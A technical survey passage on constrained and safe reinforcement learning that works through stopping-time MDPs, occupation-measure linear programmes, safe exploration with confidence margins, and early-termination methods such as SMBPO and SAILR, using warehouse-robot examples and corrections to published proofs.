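If a decision process has finitely many states and actions, a planner that knows the transition probabilities can compute the best constrained policy exactly by solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and every constraint are weighted sums of the unknowns. With added margins for error, much the same programme lets an agent learn the transition probabilities while keeping its chance of failure below a limit.

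### Choosing how to act and when to stop

Horiguchi, in *Markov Decision Processes with a Constrained Stopping Time* (2000), considers a decision maker who knows the process and chooses both a policy and a stopping time. In state $i$ the decision maker can stop and collect a terminal reward $r(i)$, or take an action $a$, pay a running cost $c(i,a)$ and move to another state. There is no discounting. The first decision comes at time 1, so the stopping time $\tau$ is 1 for a decision maker who stops at once. The constraint limits the expected stopping time:

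$$\mathbb{E}(\tau) \le \alpha$$

The decision maker may stop in state $i$ with some probability $h(i)$. Horiguchi proves that stopping probabilities that depend only on the current state do as well as rules that use the whole history. The decision maker does not need to track how much time has passed, because the limit applies to the average over runs and not to each run.

Suppose the warehouse robot waits at a counter where a new order appears every minute. A large order is worth 10 and a small one 2. The robot can take the order in front of it and stop, or lose 1 by waiting for the next, which is large with probability 0.25. The first order is small, so taking it earns 2. Holding out for a large order takes four waits on average, so it earns 10 − 4 = 6 in expectation and has an expected stopping time of 5. This exceeds a limit of $\alpha = 3$ on the expected stopping time, while taking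 the first order leaves some of the allowed time unused.

### Counting visits

Horiguchi finds the best plan between these two by changing the unknowns. Instead of searching over policies and stopping rules, the planner searches over how often the process does each thing. The running occupation measure $x(i,a)$ is the expected number of times that the process is in state $i$, takes action $a$ and continues. The stopped occupation measure $y(i)$ is the probability that it stops in state $i$:

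$$x(i,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Pr(s_t = i,\ a_t = a,\ \tau > t), \qquad y(i) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Pr(s_t = i,\ \tau = t)$$

Every arrival in a state leads either to a stop or to another action. If $\beta(i)$ is the probability of starting in state $i$ and $P(i\mid j,a)$ is the probability of moving there from $j$, then

$$y(i) + \sum_a x(i,a) = \beta(i) + \sum_{j,a} x(j,a)\,P(i\mid j,a)$$

The right side counts arrivals and the left side counts what happens to them. Each time the process continues, the stopping time grows by one, so $\mathbb{E}(\tau)$ is 1 plus the sum of all the $x(i,a)$. The whole problem becomes

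$$\max_{x,\,y\,\ge\,0}\ \sum_i r(i)\,y(i) - \sum_{i,a} c(i,a)\,x(i,a) \quad \text{subject to the balance equations and} \quad \sum_{i,a}x(i,a) \le \alpha - 1$$

Horiguchi's general formula adds the running cost, but the paper's numerical example correctly subtracts it. The paper also writes the number of continuations as arrivals times $1 - h(i)$, where $h(i)$ is the stopping probability. Both factors are unknown, so the problem looks nonlinear, and Horiguchi has to prove separately that the set of possible solutions is convex. Keeping $y$ as an unknown removes the product. The planner then recovers the stopping probability as $h(i) = y(i)/(y(i) + \sum_a x(i,a))$ and chooses among the actions in proportion to $x(i,a)$.

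At the counter, the robot should always take a large order, because giving one up loses 7 on average. The only unknown left is $x$, the expected number of times it turns down a small order. A small order is in front of it $1 + 0.75x$ times, and it ends with a large one with probability $0.25x$. Its expected return is

$$10 \times 0.25x + 2\,(1 - 0.25x) - x = 2 + x$$

The limit $\alpha = 3$ allows $x = 2$, so the best return is 4. On average, the robot then sees a small order 2.5 times and turns it down twice, so it should wait with probability 0.8 whenever the order is small. Half of its runs end with a large order. Run lengths still vary, and in about 6% of runs the robot waits six times or more.

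### One random choice per constraint

The best deterministic plan is to wait at most twice, which has an expected stopping time of 2.75 and earns 3.75. Randomizing adds the other 0.25 by using up the remaining time, as the coin toss at the dock did with a safety budget of 0.5.

With one constraint, the decision maker never needs to randomise in more than one state. Suppose a stopping rule randomises in two states. The decision maker could stop slightly more often in one and slightly less often in the other, keeping the expected stopping time the same, or do the opposite. The original occupation measure lies between the two new ones. Because the objective is linear, at least one of the new rules does at least as well as the original, and the decision maker can continue in that direction until the rule no longer randomises in one of the two states.

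Horiguchi illustrates this with a limit of $\alpha = 3$ and four states whose stopping rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 2. The optimal rule always stops in state 1, never stops in states 3 and 4, and randomises in state 2. Changing only the behaviour in state 2 gives the following results.

| Rule in state 2 | Expected stopping time | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 1.91 | 3.06 |
| Stop with probability 0.22 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
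| Never stop | 3.50 | 3.17 |

The optimal rule lies on the straight line between the other two, at the point where the expected stopping time reaches the limit.

A year later, Horiguchi's *Stopped Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* replaced the limit on time with limits on $k$ different running costs. A time limit is the special case with a single running cost of 1 per step. The paper assumes that continuing always uses up at least one of the budgets, so a decision maker cannot continue forever without incurring a cost. Under this assumption, there is an optimal pair in which the policy uses at most $k$ extra actions and the stopping rule randomises in at most $k$ states. The paper also allows several terminal rewards, and then a pair is optimal if no other pair is better under the chosen ordering of reward vectors.

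Counting the unknowns gives a slightly stronger result. A linear programme with a bounded set of solutions always has an optimum at a corner, and a corner has at most as many positive unknowns as there are constraints. With $N$ states there are $N$ balance equations and $k$ limits, so at most $N + k$ unknowns are positive. Each state that the process visits needs at least one positive unknown, for stopping or for some action. That leaves at most $k$ extra ones for the policy and the stopping rule together, where Horiguchi's theorem allows $k$ for each. (States that the process never visits do not change the count, because their balance equations contain only zeros.)

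In Horiguchi's example with two cost limits, 0.5 and 0.4, the optimal rule randomises in two of the four states and earns about 3.499. A rule that always stops in states 1 and 2 and never stops in the other two also meets both limits, but earns 3.476.

### A price for each budget

Horiguchi also solves the problem with Lagrange multipliers. Subtracting $\lambda_l$ from the objective for each unit of cost $l$ gives an unconstrained stopping problem. In the two-limit example the optimal multipliers are about 0.14 and 1.16, so slightly loosening the second limit would raise the return about eight times as much as loosening the first by the same amount.

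At the counter, an extra minute of expected time adds 1 to the return, so the right penalty is 1 per minute. Waiting for the next order then incurs a total penalty of 2. That order is worth 4 on average, 2 more than the small order in front of the robot, so waiting and stopping are equally good and the optimum can randomise between them. The penalty alone therefore does not determine what the robot should do. A robot that never takes a small order also solves the penalised problem, although its expected stopping time is 5. Horiguchi's last step is to solve the penalised problem and read off the optimal pair, but the planner must still choose a solution that respects every limit and exactly reaches each limit whose penalty is positive.

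### Reaching a goal before a forbidden state

Mazumdar and colleagues study episodes that end when the robot reaches a goal state or a forbidden state. The ending time is random because the robot's moves have random outcomes. They call the remaining states the taboo set, but "ordinary states" is a clearer name because the robot may visit them freely.

A starting state is *p*-safe under a policy if the probability of reaching a forbidden state before a goal is at most $p$. This probability turns out to be an expected sum of costs. Let $\kappa(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads straight into a forbidden state. Since the process ends at the first such entry, it can happen at most once, and the probability that it happens at all is the sum of the probabilities that it happens at each step:

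$$F^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\kappa(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Keeping $F^{\pi}(s_0)$ below $p$ is therefore a constrained MDP with cost $\kappa$, budget $p$ and no discounting. The linear programme is close to Horiguchi's. It maximises the sum of $x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the ordinary states, with the limit

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\kappa(s,a) \le p$$

The balance equations no longer contain $y$, because the robot always continues from an ordinary state.

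A robot must carry a box across a loading bay, and its chance of falling must be at most $p = 0.05$. From the floor it can go the long way round, which earns 5 and always reaches the goal, or it can step onto a ledge, which earns nothing. On the ledge it can creep to the goal for a reward of 6, or it can run for a reward of 10 with a 20% chance of falling off. The best policy always takes the ledge and then runs with probability 0.25. Its chance of falling is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and its expected reward is 7.

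This example also shows why ordinary dynamic programming fails, as Mazumdar and colleagues point out for constrained MDPs in general. Dynamic programming works backwards and picks the best action in each state regardless of how the agent got there. But what the robot may do on the ledge depends on how often it goes there. If it used the ledge in only half of its episodes, it could run half of the time it was there and still fall in only 5% of episodes. The occupation measure includes how often the robot visits the ledge.

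Mazumdar and colleagues prefer to limit risk over the whole episode rather than at each moment. If a robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden state at every step and there is no goal to end the episode, the chance that it enters one within 100 steps is 63%, and this chance approaches 100% over time. They also claim in a lemma that any robot which meets a limit at each moment will eventually enter a forbidden state with certainty. Their proof treats the probability of being in a forbidden state at a given time as a constant risk per step, which it need not be. A robot whose risk starts at 1% and halves at every step has a total risk below 2%. The constant-risk example still shows that a limit at each moment does not bound the risk of a whole episode.

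### Learning the transition probabilities without exceeding the limit

The robot does not know $P$ or $\kappa$ at first, but it knows the rewards and which states are forbidden. Before each episode it estimates the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$. It also computes an error margin for each one. If $N$ is the number of times it has tried action $a$ in state $s$, then for $N \ge 2$

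$$\epsilon(s'\mid s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{4\hat P(1-\hat P)\,L}{N}} + \frac{14L}{3(N-1)}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,K}{w}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $K$ is the number of episodes and $w$ is a small number that the designer picks. This is an empirical Bernstein inequality. Its first term shrinks when an outcome is nearly certain, because such an outcome varies little between trials. With probability at least $1 - 2w$, all true transition probabilities stay within these margins in all $K$ episodes. The plausible models are those that do so too.

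Adding up the margins over all next states gives a total margin $\hat\epsilon(s,a)$. The robot then solves

$$\max_{\tilde P,\ x}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\big(r(s,a) + \hat\epsilon(s,a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\big(\hat\kappa(s,a) + 3\hat\epsilon(s,a)\big) \le p$$

where $\tilde P$ is any plausible model, $x$ satisfies the balance equations under $\tilde P$, and $\hat\kappa$ is the estimate of $\kappa$. Optimism enters twice, through the choice of the most favourable plausible model and through the bonus $\hat\epsilon$ for actions that the robot has seldom tried. Pessimism enters through the charge of $3\hat\epsilon$ against the safety limit.

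The product of $\tilde P$ and $x$ makes this problem nonlinear, so Mazumdar and colleagues use the expected number of moves from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ as the unknown instead. Each margin then becomes a linear constraint that limits the number of moves to $s'$ to a fixed share of all moves from $s$ under $a$.

They state that whenever this problem has a solution, the resulting policy is *p*-safe with probability at least $1-2w$. The step-by-step replacement behind the value difference bound shows why. If $x$ is the occupation measure that the robot computed and $\pi$ is its policy, the true probability of failure is exactly

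$$F^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\Big(\kappa(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a) - \tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\big)F^{\pi}(s')\Big)$$

with $s'$ running over the ordinary states. The true $\kappa$ exceeds its estimate by at most $\hat\epsilon$. The true model and the optimistic one can lie on opposite sides of the estimate, so they differ by at most $2\hat\epsilon$ in total, and $F^{\pi}$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The bracket is therefore at most $\hat\kappa + 3\hat\epsilon$, and the constraint keeps the whole sum below $p$.

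A term of $2\hat\epsilon$ would be enough, because the error in $\kappa$ involves only forbidden next states and the other error involves only ordinary ones, so no margin counts toward both. The logarithm is also larger than necessary, because Mazumdar and colleagues square the whole fraction inside it instead of only $|S|$. The proof needs to cover $|S|^2|A|K$ cases.

These details matter because the charge is large. The loading bay has four states, counting the goal and the fall, and two actions. With $K = 100{,}000$ and $w = 0.05$, $L$ is 17.3. The long way round is completely safe, but the programme excludes it until the robot has taken it about 19,400 times. With the smaller charge and the smaller logarithm, about 7,000 times would be enough. Running on the ledge is even harder to certify. After 1,000 runs, $3\hat\epsilon$ is about 1.6, so the programme assigns running a failure cost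 of 1.8 instead of 0.2. Even if every other move added no failure cost, the robot could run in less than 3% of episodes, compared with 25% under the best policy.

The guarantee covers all episodes together, but it only limits the probability of a fall in each one. A robot whose probability of falling equals the limit $p = 0.05$ in each of 100,000 episodes falls about 5,000 times.

### A baseline built from single safe actions

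Until the programme has a solution, the robot needs another policy that meets the limit. Mazumdar and colleagues note that earlier work generally assumes such a policy is available. They construct one from less information. Their method needs an upper bound $T$ on the length of an episode and one safe action for each dangerous state, where a safe action is one that cannot lead directly into a forbidden state.

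The dangerous states form the proxy set, which the process must always pass through before it can reach a forbidden state. In the loading bay the ledge is the only one. The baseline acts at random outside the proxy set. Inside it, the baseline takes the safe action with probability $q$ and divides the rest equally among the other actions, where

$$q \ge 1 - \frac{p}{T}$$

At each step, the robot takes a potentially dangerous action with probability at most $1-q$. Over at most $T$ steps, the probability of failure is at most $T(1-q) \le p$.

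An episode in the loading bay has at most two steps, so $q$ must be at least 0.975. The robot picks either route from the floor with equal probability and, once on the ledge, runs 2.5% of the time. It therefore runs in one episode out of 80 and falls in one out of 400, far below the limit of one in 20. Because it takes the long way in only half of its episodes, it needs about 38,700 episodes before the programme first has a solution. After that, expansion takes a very simple form, in which each further trip by the long way lowers the penalty for that route and lets the robot try the ledge more often.

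If the robot does not know the proxy set, it must treat every ordinary state as dangerous and needs a safe action for each. If its safe action on the floor is the long way, it reaches the ledge in only 2.5% of episodes and runs in one in 1,600, twenty times less often than before. Mazumdar and colleagues report that knowing the proxy states also led to a better learned policy in their simulations.

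They support the construction with a lemma that compares states outside the proxy set with states inside it. In the printed version, the probability of failure from any outside state is no higher than from *every* proxy state. This holds only for the worst proxy state, because a robot that starts outside may enter the proxy set at its most dangerous point. The bound on the baseline does not depend on the stronger, printed version.

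### What a fixed bound on episode length excludes

Mazumdar and colleagues describe the stopping time as almost surely finite, meaning the process ends with probability one. Their formal assumption is much stronger, since it requires every episode to end within the same fixed number of steps, whatever the policy.

In a finite process this means that the robot can never visit the same ordinary state twice. If it could, some policy would keep repeating a loop, and the episode would outlast any fixed bound with positive probability. The assumption therefore excludes a robot that can step back to where it came from, or one whose wheels sometimes slip so that it stays in place. It would also exclude the robot at the counter, which may wait any number of times. The paper justifies the bound by noting that the process eventually leaves the ordinary states, but eventual exit only makes long episodes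 unlikely.

The safety argument needs less than this. The bound on the baseline still holds with the *expected* length of an episode under the baseline in place of $T$, because it adds up a risk of at most $1-q$ for each step that the robot takes. Horiguchi's constraint on $\mathbb{E}(\tau)$ is a limit of this kind. A baseline that takes 20 steps on average would need $q \ge 0.9975$ for $p = 0.05$, however long its longest episodes are. The formula for the true probability of failure under the learned policy does not use $T$. If the robot can try the same action several times in one episode, the logarithm in the error margins must change to allow for the total number of steps, not just the number of episodes.

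### How large the bonus has to be

The best safe policy typically uses the whole limit $p$, so it fails the programme's test while any of its steps carries a penalty for uncertainty. The bonus in the objective should make up for this by drawing the robot towards those steps.

Consider a mixture of the best safe policy and the baseline. The baseline has a lower probability of failure, $p_b$, so mixing in enough of it brings the total charge back down to $p$. The charge can exceed the true probability of failure by up to $4\hat\epsilon$ per step, made up of the programme's $3\hat\epsilon$ and another $\hat\epsilon$ for the error in $\hat\kappa$. The necessary share of the baseline grows with this excess and shrinks with the baseline's own safety margin, $p - p_b$. If $J^*$ and $J_b$ are the expected rewards of the two policies, then working out the share shows that a bonus of $B\hat\epsilon$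 covers the lost reward as soon as the baseline itself passes the test and

$$B \ge \frac{4\,(J^* - J_b)}{p - p_b}$$

The objective is then at least $J^*$ whenever the true model is plausible, so the robot does not underestimate the reward it could get by acting safely. A regret proof can start from this bound, because any shortfall in reward must come from uncertainty that the robot reduces by acting.

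In the loading bay, the best policy earns 7, while the baseline earns 5.55 and fails with probability 0.0025. The formula gives a bonus of about $122\hat\epsilon$. Mazumdar and colleagues use $\hat\epsilon$ itself, so this argument does not show that their robot is optimistic. The smaller bonus may do little harm here, since running has the highest immediate reward and the robot favors it anyway. The size of the bonus matters more when a useful action leads to reward only several steps later. They argue that their policy converges to the best safe one because the margins shrink to zero. But the margins shrink only for actions that the robot keeps trying, and a bonus that is too small may not ensure that the robot keeps trying them.

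DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), an algorithm by Bura and colleagues, also combines an optimistic reward with a pessimistic cost, but for episodes of a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, DOPE needs no assumption about when the process stops, and the robot may return to the same state any number of times. However, a transition error can have a larger effect. In a process that ends at the first failure, the future cost is a probability and never exceeds 1. If each of $T$ steps can incur a cost of up to 1, a wrong transition can change the future cost by as much as the number of steps left. A safety argument like the one above would then need an allowance for transition error proportional to $T$.

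### Why the state space has to be small

The problem is manageable in size when the transition probabilities are known. A robot whose state consists of four quantities, each divided into 20 levels, has 160,000 states. If the robot has five actions, Horiguchi's programme has 960,000 unknowns. The learning version by Mazumdar and colleagues has one unknown for every combination of state, action and next state, or about 128 billion.

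The amount of data is a more serious obstacle. The robot keeps a separate count for each of its 800,000 state-action pairs, and what it learns in one state does not change its estimates for neighbouring states. The total margin $\hat\epsilon$ also sums a term for every possible next state, including those the robot has never reached, so each action needs more trials in a larger model. If the robot knows in advance that an action can lead to only a few states, it can leave out the others, which shrinks both the margins and the programme. But it still has to try each action in each state many times before it can rely on that action. Methods for continuous states avoid this with models such as Gaussian processes, which also learn about nearby states from each observation.

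## Ending the episode at danger: what the agent should be paid when it stops

Mazumdar and colleagues can end an episode at a forbidden state with no terminal reward because a separate constraint limits how often the robot fails. Other methods drop the constraint and use the terminal reward to steer the agent away from danger, so its behaviour depends on the size of that reward.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take either a long route to the shelf, which always works and earns 6, or a narrow aisle. In the aisle, it delivers the box for a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise triggers the stopping rule. It can also trigger the rule on purpose by driving over a marked line. After a stop, a cautious policy takes over and earns 4. Without discounting, a planner that uses terminal reward $G$ values the aisle at $9.5 + 0.05\,G$.

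| Terminal reward | Long way | Aisle | Crossing the line | Robot's choice | What it really earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 6 | 4.5 | −100 | Long way | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 9.7 | 4 | Aisle | 9.7 |
| 11 | 6 | 10.05 | 11 | Crossing the line | 4 |

If the reward for stopping is below −70, the robot avoids the aisle, and if it is above 10, the robot tries to trigger the stop. Any value in between leads to the right choice.

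The terminal reward sets a penalty for each stop, so it cannot by itself enforce a limit on how often stops happen. If the owner allows a stop in at most 2% of runs, the robot should use the aisle in 40% of runs. But the robot never uses the aisle when the terminal reward is below −70, and always uses it when the reward is slightly above −70. At exactly −70 the robot is indifferent, as Horiguchi's penalised decision maker was between waiting and stopping.

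Researchers proposed the following five constructions between 2021 and 2023.

| Construction | What ends the episode | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Early terminated MDP (2021) | The accumulated cost exceeds the budget | A fixed low reward |
| SMBPO (2021) | The agent enters an unsafe state, perhaps several steps after this became unavoidable | A penalty that outweighs any reward collected on the way |
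| SAILR (2021) | The agent proposes an action that is too risky compared with a backup policy | −1 |
| Termination MDP (2022) | An outside observer intervenes | Nothing |
| MASE (2023) | The agent has no action left that it can certify as safe | A penalty that grows as the agent becomes more certain |

### Stopping once the agent has broken the budget

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) end an episode of at most $H$ steps as soon as the accumulated cost exceeds the budget $d$. They store the accumulated cost in the state and give the agent a fixed reward $r_e$ when the episode stops. Their central claim is that, if $r_e is low enough, the best policy in this stopped MDP is also the best in the constrained MDP and has the same value in both.

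Their proof assumes deterministic dynamics, so that each policy produces a single trajectory. A policy that keeps within the budget never triggers the stop and earns the same in both processes. A policy $\pi$ that breaks the budget at step $h_\pi$ earns its rewards up to that step plus $r_e$. The claim therefore holds if

$$r_e < \max_{\pi \text{ within budget}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t \;-\; \max_{\pi \text{ over budget}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{h_\pi} r_t$$

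If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and at least one policy stays within the budget, any $r_e$ below $-H R_{\max}$ is low enough.

Sun and colleagues state the constraint as a limit on expected cost, but their proof works only for a limit on the cost of every trajectory. The coin toss at the dock, for example, meets the budget of 0.5 on average. In the early terminated MDP, each trip by the short cut exceeds the budget and ends the episode, so with a low $r_e$ the best policy is to take the dry route every time. The two problems have different solutions here, even though the robot's moves are deterministic, because the coin-toss policy is random.

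When the dynamics are random, there may be no policy that always keeps within the budget. A very low $r_e$ then makes the robot minimise the probability of a stop and consider reward only to break ties. Suppose one route earns 10 and breaks the budget in 1% of runs, while another earns 1 and breaks it in 0.9% of runs. A run that breaks the budget earns only $r_e$. The first route is then worth $9.9 + 0.01\,r_e$ and the second $0.991 + 0.009\,r_e$, so the robot chooses the second once $r_e$ falls below about −8,900, even though an owner who accepts a 1% risk would want the first.

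The proof also compares only policies that ignore the accumulated cost. An agent that can see this cost may do better than all of them, as in *SCPO*'s example of an agent that must leave a costly state at the right step. In that case, the stopped MDP has a higher value than the constrained problem Sun and colleagues posed.

Early termination saves data because the agent does not have to learn how to behave after a violation. Sun and colleagues compare worst-case regret with and without early termination in finite deterministic processes where the agent can never leave the forbidden states. Worst-case regret without early termination is at least $|S|/(|S| - |S_c| + 1)$ times as high as with it, where $|S|$ is the total number of states and $|S_c|$ is the number of forbidden ones. If 40 of 100 states are forbidden, this factor is about 1.64.

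An agent whose episodes keep ending early sees little beyond its starting area. Sun and colleagues therefore add a recurrent neural network that summarises the last few steps, which they expect to help the agent generalise to states it has not seen. In a simulated maze with lava, their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy level and 8 of 10 on a hard one. The best of three other methods succeeded in 4 and 2 runs, respectively.

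In that maze, the agent receives a reward of −0.1 per step until it reaches the goal. An episode lasts 32 steps, so an agent that never finds the goal gets a total of −3.2. If entering the lava gave a reward of 0, that agent would do better by entering it early. Sun and colleagues set $r_e$ to −10, which makes even aimless wandering better than entering the lava. In other tasks, they found that lowering $r_e$ reduced cost but also reduced reward.

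For tasks with a positive budget, they mostly ended the episode at the first cost of any size. This worked well on their benchmarks, but they give a counterexample in which the agent starts inside a ring of costly ground. Its budget allows one crossing, but the episode ends whenever it tries to cross, so it never learns what to do outside the ring.

For safe exploration, the main weakness is that the agent receives $r_e$ only after it has exceeded the budget, so it has to cause harm to learn from the penalty.

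### Danger that the agent can no longer avoid

A car going too fast to brake before it reaches a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) calls such a state irrecoverable. In the paper's algorithm, SMBPO (Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization), the engineer specifies only which states are unsafe, such as a collision. The agent must identify irrecoverable states itself by simulating a few steps ahead in its learned model.

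The terminal reward must be low enough to outweigh whatever the agent can earn on the way to the collision. Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and suppose an action makes an unsafe state unavoidable $k$ steps later. The agent can collect at most $r_{\max}$ on each of these $k$ steps and then receives $G$. A safe action, by contrast, leaves the agent able to avoid danger forever, which earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step. The safe action is therefore always better if

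$$r_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k G < \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

Thomas and colleagues keep the agent in the unsafe state and charge it $C$ at every step, which amounts to a single terminal reward of $G = -C/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting this gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^k} - r_{\max}$$

Suppose a heavily loaded robot drives towards the edge of a dock. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot earns up to 1 per step for speed and 0 for standing still. Once it can no longer brake in time, it goes over the edge within three steps. Including the action that brings it to this point, $k = 4$. Over these four steps it can earn up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439. The terminal reward is discounted by 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so it must be below −5.24 to outweigh these earnings.

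The exponent in the published formula is one too small, because Thomas and colleagues count steps from the irrecoverable state and leave out the step into it. For this robot, the formula gives a limit of −3.72. With that terminal reward, driving over the edge is worth 3.44 − 2.44 = 1.00, more than the robot gets for standing still. The correction is small at the discount of 0.99 and the horizon of 10 steps that they use in their experiments. For rewards between 0 and 1, it lowers the limit from −10.6 to −11.7.

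A longer delay between the mistake and the collision requires a much larger penalty. At the same discount, a delay of 100 steps requires a terminal reward below −173. Thomas and colleagues therefore assume that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps.

Thomas and colleagues also assume deterministic dynamics, so an action either makes a collision unavoidable or does not. But if a wheel may slip at any moment, almost every action carries some risk. In an appendix, they sketch a version for random dynamics, in which an action is safe if the agent can afterwards keep its probability of failure below $p$. They assume that every other action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their penalty formula works only if $q\gamma^H > p$, yet they also state that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, in which case no penalty works. This is because one action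 may have a risk just below $p$ and another a risk just above it, and no penalty can ensure that the agent always prefers the first. The sketch can work only when unsafe actions are much riskier than safe ones.

To allow for errors in the learned model, the theory values each action by the worst next state possible under the model. If at least one action still has a value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the highest-valued action is safe. This guarantee does not cover the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested, which averages over several models because using the worst case appeared to discourage exploration too much.

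On four simulated walking and running robots, SMBPO obtained at least as much reward as earlier safe learning methods, with far fewer violations. Larger fixed penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning. SMBPO begins with data from a random policy and has no backup policy, so it cannot prevent violations before its model is accurate.

### A backup policy that overrules risky actions

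A trusted backup policy can prevent harm during training, however little the agent has learned. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, base their algorithm, SAILR, on such a policy, $\pi_b$. The agent fails when it enters an unsafe state, which it cannot leave, and this incurs a cost of 1 once. The expected discounted cost $V_c^{\pi}$ is therefore the probability of failure, with a failure at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$.

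SAILR computes the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ of each action the learner proposes, relative to the backup policy. If the advantage exceeds a threshold $\eta$, the backup policy chooses the action instead. The robot carries on, but the learner's episode ends there with a reward of −1.

The performance difference lemma shows how safe this arrangement is. Let $\pi'$ be the learner's policy with these interventions. Then

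$$V_c^{\pi'}(s_0) = V_c^{\pi_b}(s_0) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_c(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

An action that passes the test has an advantage of at most $\eta$. An action chosen by the backup policy has an advantage of zero on average. No step therefore adds more than $\eta$ in expectation, and

$$V_c^{\pi'}(s_0) \le V_c^{\pi_b}(s_0) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\eta = 0$, the learner is at least as safe as the backup policy, however bad its proposals are. But even a small positive $\eta$ adds up over many steps. If the backup policy fails with probability 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, setting $\eta$ to 0.001 raises the bound on the learner's failure probability to 0.11. Setting it to 0.01 raises the bound to 1.01, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

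Only steps before a failure can add risk, and this gives a better bound. The expected discounted number of such steps is $(1 - V_c^{\pi'})/(1-\gamma)$. Using it in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and solving for $V_c^{\pi'}$ gives

$$V_c^{\pi'}(s_0) \le \frac{(1-\gamma)\,V_c^{\pi_b}(s_0) + \eta}{1-\gamma+\eta}$$

For the two thresholds above, this bound is 0.10 and 0.505. Wagener and colleagues derive it on the way to their theorem and then relax it to the simpler form. (A line of their proof contains $V_c^{\pi'}$ where it should have $1 - V_c^{\pi'}$, but the next line is correct.)

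In practice the agent has to estimate the costs. Suppose its estimate for an action is never more than $\omega$ below the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Then the simpler bound holds with $\eta + \omega$ in place of $\eta$, and with the backup policy's estimated cost from the start in place of its true cost.

SAILR needs no record of accumulated cost because it limits the extra risk of each action separately. If the robot is somewhere the backup policy will probably fail too, a limit on the total forecast risk would still give the backup policy control. SAILR would let the learner try other actions there, because their extra risk relative to the backup policy (their advantage) is small or negative.

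SAILR's terminal reward of −1 can be milder than the penalties that SMBPO may need because SAILR stops the episode at the risky choice. The learner therefore collects no reward between the choice and the stop. With $k = 0$, the condition for SMBPO becomes $G < r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Rewards in SAILR are never negative, so any negative terminal reward satisfies this condition.

This argument requires that the learner always has another action that would pass the test. With exact costs and $\eta \ge 0$ it does, because the action with the lowest expected cost cannot have a positive advantage. Wagener and colleagues prove that if such an action always exists, the best policy in the stopped MDP never triggers an intervention. In one experiment with a simulated running robot, their test was a simple rule based on the predicted height of one of the robot's parts. The robot broke no constraints during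 training but was consistently unsafe afterwards, when it ran without the backup policy. They suspect that the rule rejected every action in some states.

### Why interventions have to become rare

The backup policy also keeps the learner away from whatever lies beyond an intervention. Let $P(\pi)$ be the discounted probability that policy $\pi$ would trigger one, and let $\tilde V^{\pi}$ be its value in the stopped MDP. At the stop, the policy receives −1 and loses its future reward, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1. Hence

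$$0 \le V_r^{\pi} - \tilde V^{\pi} \le \Big(1 + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi)$$

Suppose the learner finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose value in the stopped MDP is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Applying the upper bound to the best safe policy $\pi^*$ and the lower bound to $\hat\pi$ gives

$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\hat\pi} \le \varepsilon + \Big(1 + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi^*)$$

The possible loss depends on how often the backup policy would overrule the *best safe policy*. A learner can avoid every action that triggers an intervention, but it will then miss any good route that begins with such an action. With a discount of 0.99 and $P(\pi^*) = 0.05$, the bound allows a loss of 5.05 out of a possible 100, even if the learner solves the stopped MDP perfectly.

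More training does not remove this loss while the intervention rule stays the same. Wagener and colleagues propose using new data to improve the cost estimates and the backup policy. They also prove that, among all rules with $\eta = 0$ that are as safe as possible, the one based on the safest policy and its exact costs gives the learner the most room to explore. Even a backup policy that is safe from the start can be a problem if it is poor, because whether the rule allows an action depends on what would happen if that policy took over afterwards.

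The size of the penalty matters again once the learner runs without the backup policy, because the learner's probability of failure can then exceed that of $\pi'$ by up to $\varepsilon/|G|$. With $G = -1$ and a discount of 0.99, a learner within 1% of the highest possible return has $\varepsilon = 1$, so the bound gives no protection. Lowering $G$ to −10 would limit the extra risk to 0.1, while the factor in front of $P(\pi^*)$, which is $|G| + 1/(1-\gamma)$, would rise only from 101 to 110. By the paper's own analysis, a terminal reward well below −1 would give the learner a better guarantee in this case.

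### An emergency stop with a penalty that depends on certainty

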